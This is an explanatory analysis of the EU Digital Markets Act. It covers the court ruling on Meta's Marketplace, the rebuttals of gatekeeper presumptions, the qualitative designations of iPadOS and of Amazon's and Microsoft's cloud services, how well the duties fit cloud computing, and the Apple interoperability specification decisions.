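Meta left the list by making Marketplace less useful to businesses, which are among those the DMA is supposed to protect. The rule against splitting a service does not cover this, because Meta had not hidden the business users in another product. In one sense the law worked as intended, because a service that businesses no longer use is not their gateway to customers. But for a small trader who sold furniture through Marketplace, the outcome was probably worse than either designation or no regulation.

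Meta had meanwhile continued its court case over the original decision, and in June 2026 it won on Marketplace. The European Union's summary of the ruling gives two grounds. First, the Commission had relied only on data from the three years before designation and had ignored the limit on listings that Meta introduced on 31 July 2023, five weeks before the decision. That change removed the criterion officials had used to identify business users. Second, the Commission had not explained why Marketplace still connected businesses with consumers, which a service must do to count as online intermediation.

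Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson played down the ruling because Marketplace had already left the list. The annulment still matters legally because it reaches back to September 2023, whereas the removal took effect only from April 2025, and it could support a claim for damages. Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* (2026) reports a Meta spokesperson's claim that the judgment confirmed Marketplace should never have been designated. But the court found only that the Commission had not examined the changes properly, and a proper examination might have led to the same designation.

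The ruling means that in later cases the Commission has to look at what the service is on the day it decides, as well as at three years of past figures. This applies even if the firm changed the service a few weeks earlier.

### How much discretion the rebuttal restores

Ten successful rebuttals are a lot for a procedure that the law reserves for exceptional cases, given that the list held 23 services in April 2026. The thresholds evidently catch many services that the Commission does not regard as gateways. In practice they partly serve to select candidates, some of which officials then remove at their discretion.

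Most of the removals look like sensible corrections. A firm with detailed data can use the rebuttal to raise multi-homing, which the thresholds leave out. The firm bears the cost of collecting that data, and it cannot argue about market definition. The rebuttal leaves much less room for discretion than an authority has under Article 102, and the time limits keep it from delaying designation for years.

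The time limits understate the work involved. Before Meta notified the Commission in July 2023, the two had met at least six times over eight months, and the Commission had sent at least seven requests for information. Firms and officials can therefore argue at length over borderline cases before the 45 working days begin.

The Commission has the most discretion when it accepts a rebuttal. The successful firm will not sue, so a court will examine the decision only if somebody else brings a case, as Opera did over Edge. A firm whose rebuttal is rejected has every reason to go to court, and judges have found errors in the Commission's reasoning in both the ByteDance and Meta cases. Earlier acceptances also have limited value as precedents. When Meta cited the treatment of Gmail and iMessage, the General Court answered that the Commission must assess each case individually and is not bound by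 its decisions about other firms. A firm can therefore predict from its numbers whether it will have to notify, but it will find it harder to predict whether a rebuttal will succeed.

Article 3(5) can correct only the false positives, because a service that falls short of the thresholds has no presumption to rebut.

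## Designation without the numbers and the case of cloud computing

The DMA corrects false negatives through Article 3(8). If a firm misses one or more thresholds but still meets the three underlying requirements, the Commission must designate it after a market investigation. Lawyers call this qualitative designation. The Commission has used it for three services: Apple's iPadOS tablet operating system in April 2024, and the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft in December 2026.

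Below the thresholds, no presumption applies, so the burden of proof moves from the firm to the Commission, which must establish each requirement with evidence. In *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a critique of the cloud cases, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that proof of one requirement cannot replace proof of another. High turnover may show that a firm has a significant impact on the internal market, but it does not show that businesses need the firm's service to reach their customers.

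### What the Commission weighs

| Factor in Article 3(8) | What the Commission looks at |
|---|---|
| Size | Turnover, market value, operations and position |
| Users | The number of end users, and of businesses that use the service to reach them |
| Network effects and data | Whether the service improves as more people join, and whether the firm holds data that gives it an advantage |
| Scale and scope | Advantages from being large or from offering many products, including outside the EU |
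| Lock-in | Costs and habits that stop users from switching or from using several services |
| Corporate structure | Whether the firm can subsidise one business from another, combine their data or extend its strength into new markets |
| Other features | Any other structural characteristic of the business or the service |

The Commission uses whichever of these factors are relevant. EU legislators gave them no weights and set no minimum score, so a firm cannot work out its own status as it can with the thresholds. But officials can consider things the thresholds don't measure, especially how hard it is for users to leave. They must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers with other digital companies, so a firm may qualify because of a deal it has not yet completed.

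Article 3(8) sets no minimum size either. In a recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the legislators only asked the Commission to consider carefully whether a small or medium-sized firm could substantially undermine contestability.

Under Article 17, the Commission should try to send the firm its preliminary findings within six months and finish the investigation within 12. The firm can read the Commission's file and has at least 14 days to reply in writing. The Commission may base its final decision only on findings to which the firm had a chance to respond. It can designate a firm on the facts available if the firm seriously and persistently fails to comply with measures such as requests for information.

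### iPadOS, a near miss

On 5 September 2023, the day it designated Apple for iOS, the Commission opened an investigation into iPadOS, which had about 11 times the required number of business users but fewer than the required 45 million monthly end users. According to LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025), the Commission found that the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise soon. iPads made up 30% to 40% of the tablets sold in the EU in 2022. The Commission also concluded that iPad owners found it hard to switch, partly because Apple's devices work smoothly together while Apple denies or restricts the same connections for other firms' products. It designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, less than eight months after opening the investigation.

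Waiting for iPadOS to meet the numerical thresholds would have taken much longer. If it had first reached 45 million users in 2024, it would have needed to stay above that threshold through 2025 and 2026 before the law presumed that Apple's position was entrenched.

But the iPadOS case was easy, because Apple had narrowly missed one threshold and iPadOS closely resembled a system the Commission had already designated. The case offered little guidance on services for which user numbers are almost meaningless.

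### The lighter duties for firms that are not yet entrenched

Article 17(4) sets out the DMA's lower tier, for firms that will foreseeably become entrenched. The Commission may choose one or more of these nine duties:

| Article | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|
| 5(3) | Let businesses offer different prices or conditions elsewhere |
| 5(4) | Let businesses promote offers to customers and deal with them outside the platform |
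| 5(5) | Let users open content in a business's app even if they bought it elsewhere |
| 5(6) | Let businesses and users complain to public authorities |
| 6(4) | Let users install apps and app stores from other sources on its operating system |
| 6(7) | Let other firms' products work with the features of its operating system or virtual assistant |
| 6(9) | Let end users take their data elsewhere |
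| 6(10) | Give businesses access to the data that they and their customers generate |
| 6(13) | Let businesses and users end the service without undue difficulty |

The Commission may impose only duties that are appropriate and necessary to stop the firm from becoming entrenched "by unfair means". Most of the nine available duties help users and businesses to go elsewhere. The legislators left out several more intrusive duties, including the ban on favouring the gatekeeper's own products in rankings, so a young marketplace in this tier could still list its own goods first.

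The Commission has never used the lighter tier. Article 17(4) applies only to designations under Article 3(8), and there have been three. Apple had to meet the ordinary duties for iPadOS, and the Commission found that the two cloud services had held a durable position for many years.

Timing may be one reason. Officials could open an investigation into Larkmere, the invented video-sharing firm, in January 2027, once they had its 2026 figures. If they took the full 12 months, the lighter duties would start around July 2028, only about four months before the ordinary presumption would bring in the full duties.

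Officials would have had to begin in early 2025 to gain two years. Larkmere was then below the turnover, market value and end-user thresholds, so the Commission would have had to prove Larkmere's impact and importance as a gateway as well as predict its future. That prediction would also have to hold up in court. In the Facebook Marketplace ruling, the General Court criticised the Commission for "vague and hypothetical" reasoning about a change that had already happened, and a forecast is harder to support. The tier best suits firms whose rise is obvious to officials well before it appears in three years of user numbers.

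### Why cloud providers stayed below the thresholds

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet, mostly through enterprise contracts, which make users hard to count. The user count excludes the people their customers serve.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) could host many travel companies and add almost nothing to its totals of end users and business users. If a travel company runs its booking app on AWS and ten million people use the app each month, none of them counts as an AWS end user. They deal with the travel company and probably do not know that AWS is involved. The travel company may not count as a business user either, although it sells to the public, because the annex counts only businesses that provide cloud services on the provider's infrastructure.

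Neither AWS nor Microsoft Azure reached the user thresholds, even though their parent companies easily exceed the financial ones. Yet AWS held 28% of the world market in the first quarter of 2026 and Microsoft 21%, ahead of Google's 14%, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited by ICLE. AWS and Azure together hold more than half of the EU market. European providers held only 15% of the European market in 2024, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026).

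### From investigation to designation

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three market investigations into cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025). Two concern whether Amazon should be a gatekeeper for AWS and Microsoft for Azure. The third, under Article 19, concerns whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair or anticompetitive practices in the sector. Officials from the Dutch competition authority, which had earlier studied the cloud market, joined the Commission's team for all three.

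The Commission published its reasons for opening the two company investigations in December 2025. It cited significant market shares and integrated product suites that risked locking customers in, according to MLex's *Amazon, Microsoft decisions on cloud scrutiny published by EU* (2025).

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, they should be designated as gatekeepers for cloud computing. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the grounds. Both firms were already gatekeepers for other services, which made their significant impact on the internal market easy to establish. Their capacity and investment seemed to have outpaced those of competitors, and their customers appeared to face high switching costs. The Commission also said that the firms'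 AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the extra demand within their own ecosystems.

The final decisions followed on 8 December 2026, nearly three weeks after the 12-month target. The Commission gave five main reasons in the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*:

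- AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU.
- They are important gateways for businesses that need to deploy, operate and expand digital services for consumers, in industries such as travel, healthcare, finance and retail.
- They have held a durable leading position for nearly two decades.
- The size of their operations and the breadth of their products create strong dependence, and proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to switch.
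- Large investments in AI services, which businesses increasingly need, reinforce these characteristics.

The Commission found that the two firms were already entrenched and that AI investment was strengthening their position. It did not argue that AI would entrench them later. This reasoning is safer in court, because the designations could stand even if the judges rejected the point about AI.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until 8 June 2027. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon announced it would challenge its designation in court. A court case does not suspend the duties unless a judge orders a suspension. The earlier rulings on ByteDance, Meta and Apple concerned designations under the presumption, so the EU courts have yet to explain how much proof the Commission needs under Article 3(8).

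### Is a cloud provider a gateway?

ICLE argues that cloud computing is something businesses buy to make their products, like electricity or payroll software. A company that hosts an app on AWS does not reach its customers "through" AWS in any way those customers notice. If being essential were enough, any large supplier could qualify as a gatekeeper. Amazon makes much the same argument.

The wording of the law answers part of this objection. The legislators listed cloud computing as a core platform service, and Recital 14 refers to services with the capacity to "affect" many users, which they can do without direct contact. ICLE accepts that cloud services are eligible for designation but disputes whether the Commission has shown that these two are gateways.

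That part of the objection is harder to answer, especially after the Commission accepted that Gmail was not an important gateway. A website hosted on Azure is similar to a Gmail inbox. Customers can visit it wherever it is hosted, and may never know if its owner switches providers. Microsoft mainly influences how expensive and risky the switch is.

The Commission can reply that a business whose software depends on one provider's proprietary features has no other practical way to serve its customers, at least for several years. On this reading, the provider is a gateway because it controls the conditions under which the business can operate. The argument is plausible, but it depends mostly on lock-in. Amazon's lawyers can say that lock-in is evidence for the separate requirement of an entrenched position, and that the Commission has used it twice.

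Supporters of the designations put more weight on dependence. The Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, had argued in June in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* that the two firms lock in customers, lock out competitors and extract rents from European businesses and governments. In *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, released after the final decisions, its director, Max von Thun, pointed to a Microsoft outage the previous month. Kirkwood writes that the outage lasted from 12 to 14 November and disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing.

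The outage shows how many organisations rely on Microsoft, but a long power cut would show the same about an electricity company. Von Thun also warns of foreign interference through American cloud services. That risk may be a good reason for industrial policy, and the Commission itself mentioned Europe's strategic autonomy when it announced the investigations. But the risk is irrelevant to the legal test, which applies to European and American firms alike.

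### Are the positions entrenched?

ICLE has more data on this question than on the first, and some of it is persuasive. AWS's worldwide share fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026. Oracle has grown, and so have the "neoclouds", specialised firms that rent out computing power for AI. Neoclouds now have about 5% of the market, and five of them are among the 30 largest providers. The market grew by 35% in a year, to $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gives newcomers plenty of new business to compete for.

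The evidence on prices is weaker. The economists Byrne, Corrado and Sichel adjusted for improvements in quality and found that AWS's prices fell quickly between 2009 and 2016, and faster after Microsoft and Google became serious rivals. But those figures are ten years old, and ICLE acknowledges that the list prices of some services have barely changed since the mid-2010s. It points instead to better quality and large negotiated discounts.

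Many customers also use more than one provider. In a 2026 survey of 753 cloud decision-makers by the software company Flexera, 83% ran workloads on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% used both. ByteDance emphasised similar multi-homing in the TikTok case, but customers who use two cloud providers may still be unable to move easily between them. A hospital might keep its patient records on Azure and its website on AWS, and find both very hard to transfer. Competition for the hospital's next project could still be fierce, and ICLE argues that this competition also restrains the terms offered to existing customers. That depends on whether providers can treat new and old workloads differently, for example by giving generous credits only to new customers.

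AI has brought new firms, known as neoclouds, into the business of renting out raw computing power. But a company that builds a product on its cloud provider's own AI tools may find it harder to leave that provider. Both can happen at once, so the growth of the neoclouds does not refute the Commission's point about AI investment.

On balance, the evidence suggests that new customers have real choices and established ones have far fewer. The DMA does not say how much choice each group can have before a firm's position no longer counts as entrenched. The Commission has the simpler argument, since two firms that have led a fast-growing market for nearly two decades look durable by any ordinary standard. However, a long lead alone does not prove that rivals cannot challenge them, and the Commission now has to persuade the judges without a presumption in its favour.

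### The absence of Google Cloud

Microsoft told reporters that the Commission risked distorting competition by designating Microsoft and AWS while overlooking the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini, Google's AI model (Faisal, 2026). *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, which reports the objection, draws on Reuters and Computer Weekly.

ICLE argues that when the Commission acts against firms below the thresholds, the general EU principle of equal treatment requires it to justify treating similar firms differently. The Commission has to designate a firm that meets the thresholds unless the firm's rebuttal succeeds, so that firm cannot complain that others escaped. Below the thresholds, the Commission chooses whom to investigate, and nothing in the DMA explains why a worldwide share of 21% should lead to designation and one of 14% should not. If the reason is that Google has fewer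 users, the Commission has in effect set an unpublished lower threshold.

The objection shows a weakness in qualitative designation, but it may not help Microsoft much. The Commission's discretion lies mainly in deciding whether to open an investigation. Once it finds that a firm meets the requirements, it "shall" designate that firm under Article 3(8). If Google Cloud also meets them, the natural remedy is to designate Google as well. The Open Markets Institute Europe wants this and cites Google Cloud's place in Alphabet's wider business. Until the Commission investigates Google or explains why it has not, Google will compete with two rivals that have duties it does not.

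The Commission's reliance on the two firms' combined share is a related problem, because AWS and Azure compete with each other and each has to qualify individually. A judge will want evidence that AWS is a gateway regardless of Azure's share.

### Which duties fit cloud services

Even a lawful designation achieves little if the duties do not address the problem. EU legislators wrote most of the DMA's duties with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. The ratings below follow from the wording of each duty.

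| Duty | What it means for a cloud provider | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No use of business users' data to compete with them, 6(2) | It may not study non-public data from services it hosts in order to build rival products | Good |
| Access to data for business users, 6(10) | Hosted businesses get free, continuous access to the data that they and their customers generate | Good |
| Fair terms for leaving, 6(13) | It may not impose disproportionate conditions on customers who end a contract | Good |
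| Freedom to complain, 5(6) | It may not stop customers from reporting it to public authorities | Good |
| Data portability for end users, 6(9) | Customers that count as end users can transfer their data continuously to another provider | Good for data, but it does not move software |
| Switching between applications, 6(6) | It may not restrict customers from choosing other firms' software on its cloud | Promising but untested |
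| No forced sign-up to other core platform services, 5(8) | Microsoft may not make LinkedIn a condition for using Azure | Partial, because many bundled products are not core platform services |
| No forced use of identity or payment services, 5(7) | It may not require a hosted business to use its own login system in the services that business offers | Partial |
| Consent before combining personal data, 5(2) | It needs users' consent to combine their personal data with data from its other services | Partial, because the main complaints concern businesses |
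| Promotion of offers and use of outside purchases, 5(4) and 5(5) | These duties assume that businesses find or serve customers through the platform | Poor |
| Freedom to set other prices elsewhere, 5(3) | It covers prices on marketplaces and similar services | None |
| Technical interoperability, 6(7) | It covers only operating systems and virtual assistants | None |
| Choice of apps and default settings, 6(3) and 6(4) | They cover operating systems and, in part, browsers and virtual assistants | None |
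| No self-preferencing in rankings, 6(5) | The legal definition of "ranking" omits cloud services | None |
| Fair general conditions of access, 6(12) | It covers only app stores, search engines and social networks | None |
| Advertising data, search data and messaging, 5(9), 5(10), 6(8), 6(11) and 7 | They cover only those kinds of service | None |

Faisal reports that a Commission official described the obligations in similar terms. Providers will have to give access to data and let customers transfer it, may not use information from hosted services to compete with third parties, and may not impose disproportionate financial penalties or data retention periods on customers who leave. Kirkwood adds that officials could use Article 6(6) to separate software from the cloud service a provider sells it with.

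Under the DMA, a retailer that wants to move from AWS to a smaller European provider should be able to take its data and leave without a disproportionate penalty. But if its ordering system relies on an AWS database that works differently from other providers' databases, the retailer would have to rewrite part of that system. None of the duties requires Amazon to make its database compatible with a rival's. The Commission identified proprietary features of this kind as a main cause of dependence, yet the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) does not cover cloud services. The Open Markets Institute Europe went further than the text supports when it listed interoperability with other providers among the new obligations.

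Microsoft's licence terms are another difficult case. Customers pay considerably more to run Windows Server and SQL Server on rival clouds than on Microsoft's own cloud, Azure. ICLE considers this the best-supported complaint in the cloud market, but the DMA's ban on forced subscriptions does not cover higher prices, and no other duty clearly does. Google complained to the Commission about these terms under Article 102, then withdrew its complaint in November 2025 after the DMA investigations began. Competition law might have resolved the complaint, but the DMA, which was supposed to be faster, may not cover it.

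A separate EU law, the Data Act, also addresses some of these problems. It requires all cloud providers, whatever their size, to remove barriers to switching, and bans switching charges entirely from 12 January 2027. These charges include "egress fees" for moving data out, which Google, AWS and Microsoft had already cut or abolished for departing customers in 2024. ICLE argues that the Commission should have waited to see how well the Data Act works, and notes that the UK authority accepted voluntary commitments from the same two firms. The Commission regards the Data Act and the designations as complementary. The DMA's ban on using customers' data to compete with them supports that view, since easier switching alone would not stop providers from doing this.

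According to Faisal, Andrew DeVore, a senior Amazon lawyer, wrote that designation could deter investment in infrastructure, slow access to cloud and AI services and raise costs for European organisations. The duties that best fit cloud services would not obviously have such large effects, because they mostly concern data and contract terms. A broad interoperability duty would cost more, which would make Amazon's warning stronger.

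### What the Article 19 investigation could change

The investigation into the duties themselves was still open on 8 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026). It covers obstacles to interoperability, restricted access to data, product bundling and unbalanced contract terms. The existing duties deal reasonably well with access to data, partly with bundling and contract terms, and hardly at all with interoperability between clouds.

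ICLE calls the Commission's sequence backward because the Commission designated the firms before finding out whether the duties suited them. A practical argument for designating first is that the duties that do fit can start to apply in June 2027. Any later extension would also bind only designated gatekeepers, so without the two designations, a new cloud duty under the DMA would have applied to no one.

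The Commission would not always need a new law to fill the gaps. Under Article 12, it can extend a duty from one category of core platform service to another through a delegated act. For example, it could try to make cloud computing services subject to the interoperability duty or the rule on fair conditions of access. The Parliament and the Council would have to agree to an entirely new duty. Faisal reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has said cloud providers may face interoperability requirements in future.

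The Commission has 18 months for the investigation, so its report is due around 18 May 2027, three weeks before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply with the existing duties. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act the same day, an extended duty could not take effect before mid-July 2027 because of the two-month objection period.

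## The duties that follow designation

The DMA's duties have applied to the first gatekeepers since March 2024 and will apply to AWS and Azure from June 2027. They appear in three articles. Article 5 contains nine duties that a gatekeeper has to follow as written. Article 6 contains another 12, which the Commission can spell out for a particular gatekeeper in a specification decision. Article 7 applies only to messaging services and takes effect in stages over four years.

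A gatekeeper must comply with Article 6 without waiting for a specification decision. The duties in Articles 5 and 6 both start six months after designation, and Article 8 requires the firm to demonstrate that its measures are effective. A firm that adds a new option to its settings menu may therefore have to show that people can find and use it.

Article 5 is sometimes hard to follow as written. Under Article 5(4), developers may promote outside offers "free of charge", but a recital allows an app store to charge a fee for introducing a new customer to a developer. The law does not fix the size of that fee or the period over which the store may collect it. In March 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Alphabet was charging too much for too long.

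The Commission cannot settle such a question with a specification decision, because it can issue one for Article 5 only when it suspects circumvention. It can publish general guidelines or, after a market investigation, adopt a delegated act that applies to all gatekeepers. Its main formal tool against a single gatekeeper is a non-compliance proceeding. Its first two fines under the Act, in April 2025, were both for breaches of Article 5.

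### What the duties stop and what they open

A firm with several large services can build a fuller picture of each person than any rival with only one. Article 5(2) stops a gatekeeper from combining personal data across its services, or using data from one service in another, unless the person has been given a specific choice and has consented. The same rule applies when the gatekeeper uses personal data from other firms' websites and apps for advertising. The gatekeeper must still offer people who refuse an equivalent but less personalised service, and may not ask them for consent again for the same purpose within a year.

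The rule on outside offers lets businesses sell to customers without going through the gatekeeper's store. If a music-streaming company sells a subscription on its website, Article 5(5) lets the customer use it in the company's iPhone app. Under Article 5(7), the gatekeeper also cannot require the company to use the gatekeeper's payment system. Together, these rules make it harder for an app store to collect a commission on every sale.

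Self-preferencing means favouring your own products over similar ones from other firms. Article 6(5) bans it in rankings, and in the crawling and indexing that search engines use to find and store pages. The ban covers more than the order of results. In its preliminary findings on Google Search, the European Commission also objected to dedicated spaces where Google's own services appeared with richer formats and filters. Officials have discussed similar concerns about own-brand goods with Amazon.

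Many people never change the settings that come with a device. Article 6(3) therefore requires a gatekeeper to show users a choice screen with the main available providers when they first use its listed browser, search engine or virtual assistant. The gatekeeper must also let users easily change defaults and uninstall apps, except for apps that are essential to the system and that no other firm could technically offer separately. After the Commission opened an investigation, Apple improved its browser choice screen, let users change more defaults, such as those for calls and password managers, and made Safari and the App Store removable.

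Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to allow apps and app stores from other sources on phones and computers. Article 6(7) requires them to give such software, and other firms' devices, access free of charge to the same operating system and hardware features that their own products use. Under both rules, gatekeepers can protect the integrity of their systems, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified.

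The data portability duty in Article 6(9) makes it easier to leave a service. Talks with the Commission led Alphabet to let people make a single request for future data, which then arrives daily, weekly or monthly. Alphabet and Apple also developed a way to move data between Android phones and iPhones.

Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper to share data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival search engines, which can use it to improve. The gatekeeper may charge a fair price and must first anonymise any personal data. Anonymisation can conflict with the purpose of the rule, because rare queries are especially valuable to a small search engine and are also the most likely to identify somebody. In July 2026 the Commission adopted specification decisions for Google on search data and interoperability.

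### Messaging services open in stages

Article 7 requires a gatekeeper to connect its listed messaging apps with rival apps whose providers request it. Someone who prefers a small app can then write to friends on WhatsApp without joining WhatsApp, which weakens the network effect that keeps people there.

| What a rival app can ask for | When the duty starts | Date for WhatsApp and Messenger |
|---|---|---|
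| Text, images, voice messages and files between two people | Six months after designation | March 2024 |
| The same functions in group chats | Two years after designation | September 2025 |
| Voice and video calls, including group calls | Four years after designation | September 2027 |

The gatekeeper must publish its technical and contractual terms, then connect another provider's messaging app within three months of a reasonable request. It must preserve the level of security it gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. In exceptional cases, the Commission can extend the deadlines if the gatekeeper shows that it needs more time to make the connection work safely. Each user can choose whether to use the connection.

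In November 2025, 20 months after the first deadline for messaging interoperability, two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, announced that they would connect with WhatsApp. The interoperability duties are the only ones in the DMA that expand on a fixed schedule. Meta has to add calls in 2027 whether WhatsApp has grown or shrunk, as long as the service remains designated.

### From dialogue to a binding decision

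The duties do not become stricter as a service grows, but the Commission can prescribe in increasing detail how a gatekeeper must meet them. Most of that detail comes from regulatory dialogue. After long talks, for example, Alphabet stopped requiring people to have a Gmail account to create a Google account. The Commission also holds public workshops where businesses and consumer groups can question gatekeepers about their measures. After discussions with civil society groups, it added rules to make participants' ties to gatekeepers transparent.

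An informal understanding is quick to change, but it gives outsiders little to rely on. If talks do not settle how a duty under Article 6 or 7 should work, the Commission can open specification proceedings on its own initiative. A gatekeeper can ask for them too, though the Commission may decline. The procedure has a six-month timetable:

1. The Commission opens proceedings.
2. Within three months, it sends the gatekeeper its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It also publishes a summary so that other firms can comment.
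3. The gatekeeper responds, and the Digital Markets Advisory Committee gives its opinion.
4. Within six months of the opening, the Commission adopts a binding decision.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Interoperability by design or denial* (2025) compares the preliminary findings to a statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case against a firm under competition law. But a specification decision contains instructions and no penalty, and the Commission can issue one without deciding whether the firm has broken the law. It can still open a separate case about a breach, and it can revise its instructions if the facts change or the measures prove ineffective.

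No size threshold triggers these measures. They have to be proportionate to the circumstances of the gatekeeper and the service, so officials could ask less of a smaller firm. But officials also choose which firms and duties to specify measures for. In practice, the level of detail depends on how hard a duty is to apply, how much the parties disagree and how many officials the Commission can spare.

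### The March 2025 decisions on Apple

The first two specification decisions concerned Apple's interoperability duty under Article 6(7). The Commission opened the proceedings on 19 September 2024 and adopted the decisions on 19 March 2025. One decision covers connected devices such as watches and headphones, which were the subject of many of the requests Apple had received. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), 63 businesses, users and other parties commented on the draft measures. The Commission had asked them whether the measures were complete and feasible, and whether Apple could meet the deadlines.

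The table shows the nine iPhone features Apple has to open. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, a guide for businesses.

| Feature | What Apple has to allow | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Other firms' watches can show images and let users reply, as the Apple Watch does | 1 June 2026 |
| Background execution | A device's iPhone app can keep working when the user is not looking at it | Partly by the end of 2025, fully by the end of 2026 |
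| Automatic audio switching | Headphones can move from a computer's music to an incoming call on the phone | 1 June 2026, with one function due by 1 June 2027 |
| Direct Wi-Fi connections | Other devices can exchange large amounts of data with an iPhone without a local network | With iOS 26, then within nine months of the next version of the technical standard |
| Close-range file transfer | Developers can build full alternatives to Apple's AirDrop | Partly by 1 June 2026, fully by the end of 2026 |
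| Media casting | Developers can build full alternatives to AirPlay, which sends video and sound to a television | End of 2026 |
| Short-range radio (NFC) | Apps can load payment details onto a ring or bracelet and read payment cards | End of 2025 |
| Pairing by proximity | New devices can connect when the user holds them near the phone | 1 June 2026 |
| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Devices can join the networks saved on the phone | End of 2025, with further network information by 1 June 2026 |

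For all nine features, Apple has to give other firms access that is free, well documented and as effective as the access its own products have, without extra settings or steps for the user. When Apple improves one of the features for its own devices, it has to offer the improvement to other firms as soon as it becomes available to Apple. The obligation therefore expands with Apple's products, without a new Commission decision each time.

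The second decision covers how Apple handles requests for access to any other feature of iOS or iPadOS. A headphone maker, for example, can first ask Apple for a technical description of the feature it wants. After the maker submits a request, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether the request is eligible and 40 to provide a project plan. Development may take six, 12 or 18 months depending on complexity, and the whole process may take no more than 24 months. That is a long wait for a function that Apple's headphones already have, but the deadline lets the maker plan.

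If Apple rejects the request, it must explain why and notify the Commission. The maker can ask an internal Apple board to review the decision and can then go to an independent conciliator, whom Apple pays if the maker is a small or medium-sized firm. The conciliator's recommendation is binding only if both sides agree to it. Apple must also keep the maker's confidential information away from the teams that build its own competing products. Apple had to put most of these rules in place by 20 May 2025 and the dispute procedures by 21 July 2025.

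### Apple's response

Apple challenged both decisions before the General Court. Digital Watch's *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling* reports that Apple argued the measures would undermine privacy, harm innovation and benefit "data-hungry" companies such as Meta and Samsung.

The privacy concern has some merit. A list of saved Wi-Fi networks can reveal where a person lives, works and travels, and Apple has to let other firms' devices use it. The Commission says Apple may apply the same user controls and permissions to those devices as it does to its own. Other firms remain subject to EU data protection law. This treats Apple and its competitors equally, but it does not help a user who trusts Apple more than the maker of a cheap bracelet and grants permission without much thought.

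Apple had already challenged the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) in its case against designation. At a hearing in October 2025, it said the DMA imposed "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" and conflicted with EU protections for security, privacy and property, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). In July 2026, the General Court declined to consider the challenge to Article 6(7). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the provision is not the legal basis for designation, so Apple could not have the designation annulled by challenging it.

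The court therefore left open whether the interoperability duty itself is lawful. Crofts (2026), in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*, notes that Apple will have another opportunity to argue that it is not. Apple's challenge to the specification decisions is the obvious place to do so, since those decisions rest directly on Article 6(7).

Apple has meanwhile been changing its products. The European Commission reported that developers could test proximity pairing and improved notifications in a trial version of iOS 26.3 from 15 December 2025. *Legal Corner* (2026), published by the Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that intervened in court against Apple, describes developers who still face uncertainty, delays and refusals when they request access. The two accounts are compatible, because Apple can deliver the nine features that officials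 specified in detail while resisting requests for others.

Apple has also withheld products. In June 2026 it announced that the iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 updates for iPhones and iPads would launch in the EU without Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching the assistant while safely supporting competing ones. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Apple gave no date for a later release.

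Siri AI was still due to reach EU users on Mac computers, whose operating system is not on the gatekeeper list. This supports Apple's claim that the DMA influenced the decision but does not show that a safe solution was impossible. Apple also has an interest in making the law unpopular with its customers. Either way, a duty to share each new feature gives a gatekeeper a reason to delay that feature in the EU, which is a problem for the Commission.

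### Reports, compliance officers and notice of acquisitions

Other duties help the Commission monitor the gatekeepers. Within six months of designation, each firm must submit a detailed report on how it complies with Articles 5, 6 and 7, and publish a summary. It must update both at least once a year. The firm writes the report itself, and the DMA does not require an independent audit of it.

Article 15 requires a second report, an independently audited description of the techniques the gatekeeper uses to profile consumers. The Commission passes it to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities. The public gets an overview from which the firm can leave out business secrets. All seven gatekeepers submitted updated reports in 2025. The audited description does not by itself restrict profiling, but data protection authorities can use it in their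 own cases.

Under Article 28, a gatekeeper must also have a compliance function that is independent of its commercial operations. The head of that function reports directly to the firm's management body and can be removed only with that body's approval. This protects compliance officers from the managers of individual products, but it protects them much less from a management body that is reluctant to comply.

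Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned mergers and acquisitions involving digital services or data collection. They must do so before completing the deal, even if it is too small for ordinary merger control. Article 14 gives the Commission no power to block the deal. The Commission shares the information with national authorities, which can use it to ask for a review under the EU's separate merger law.

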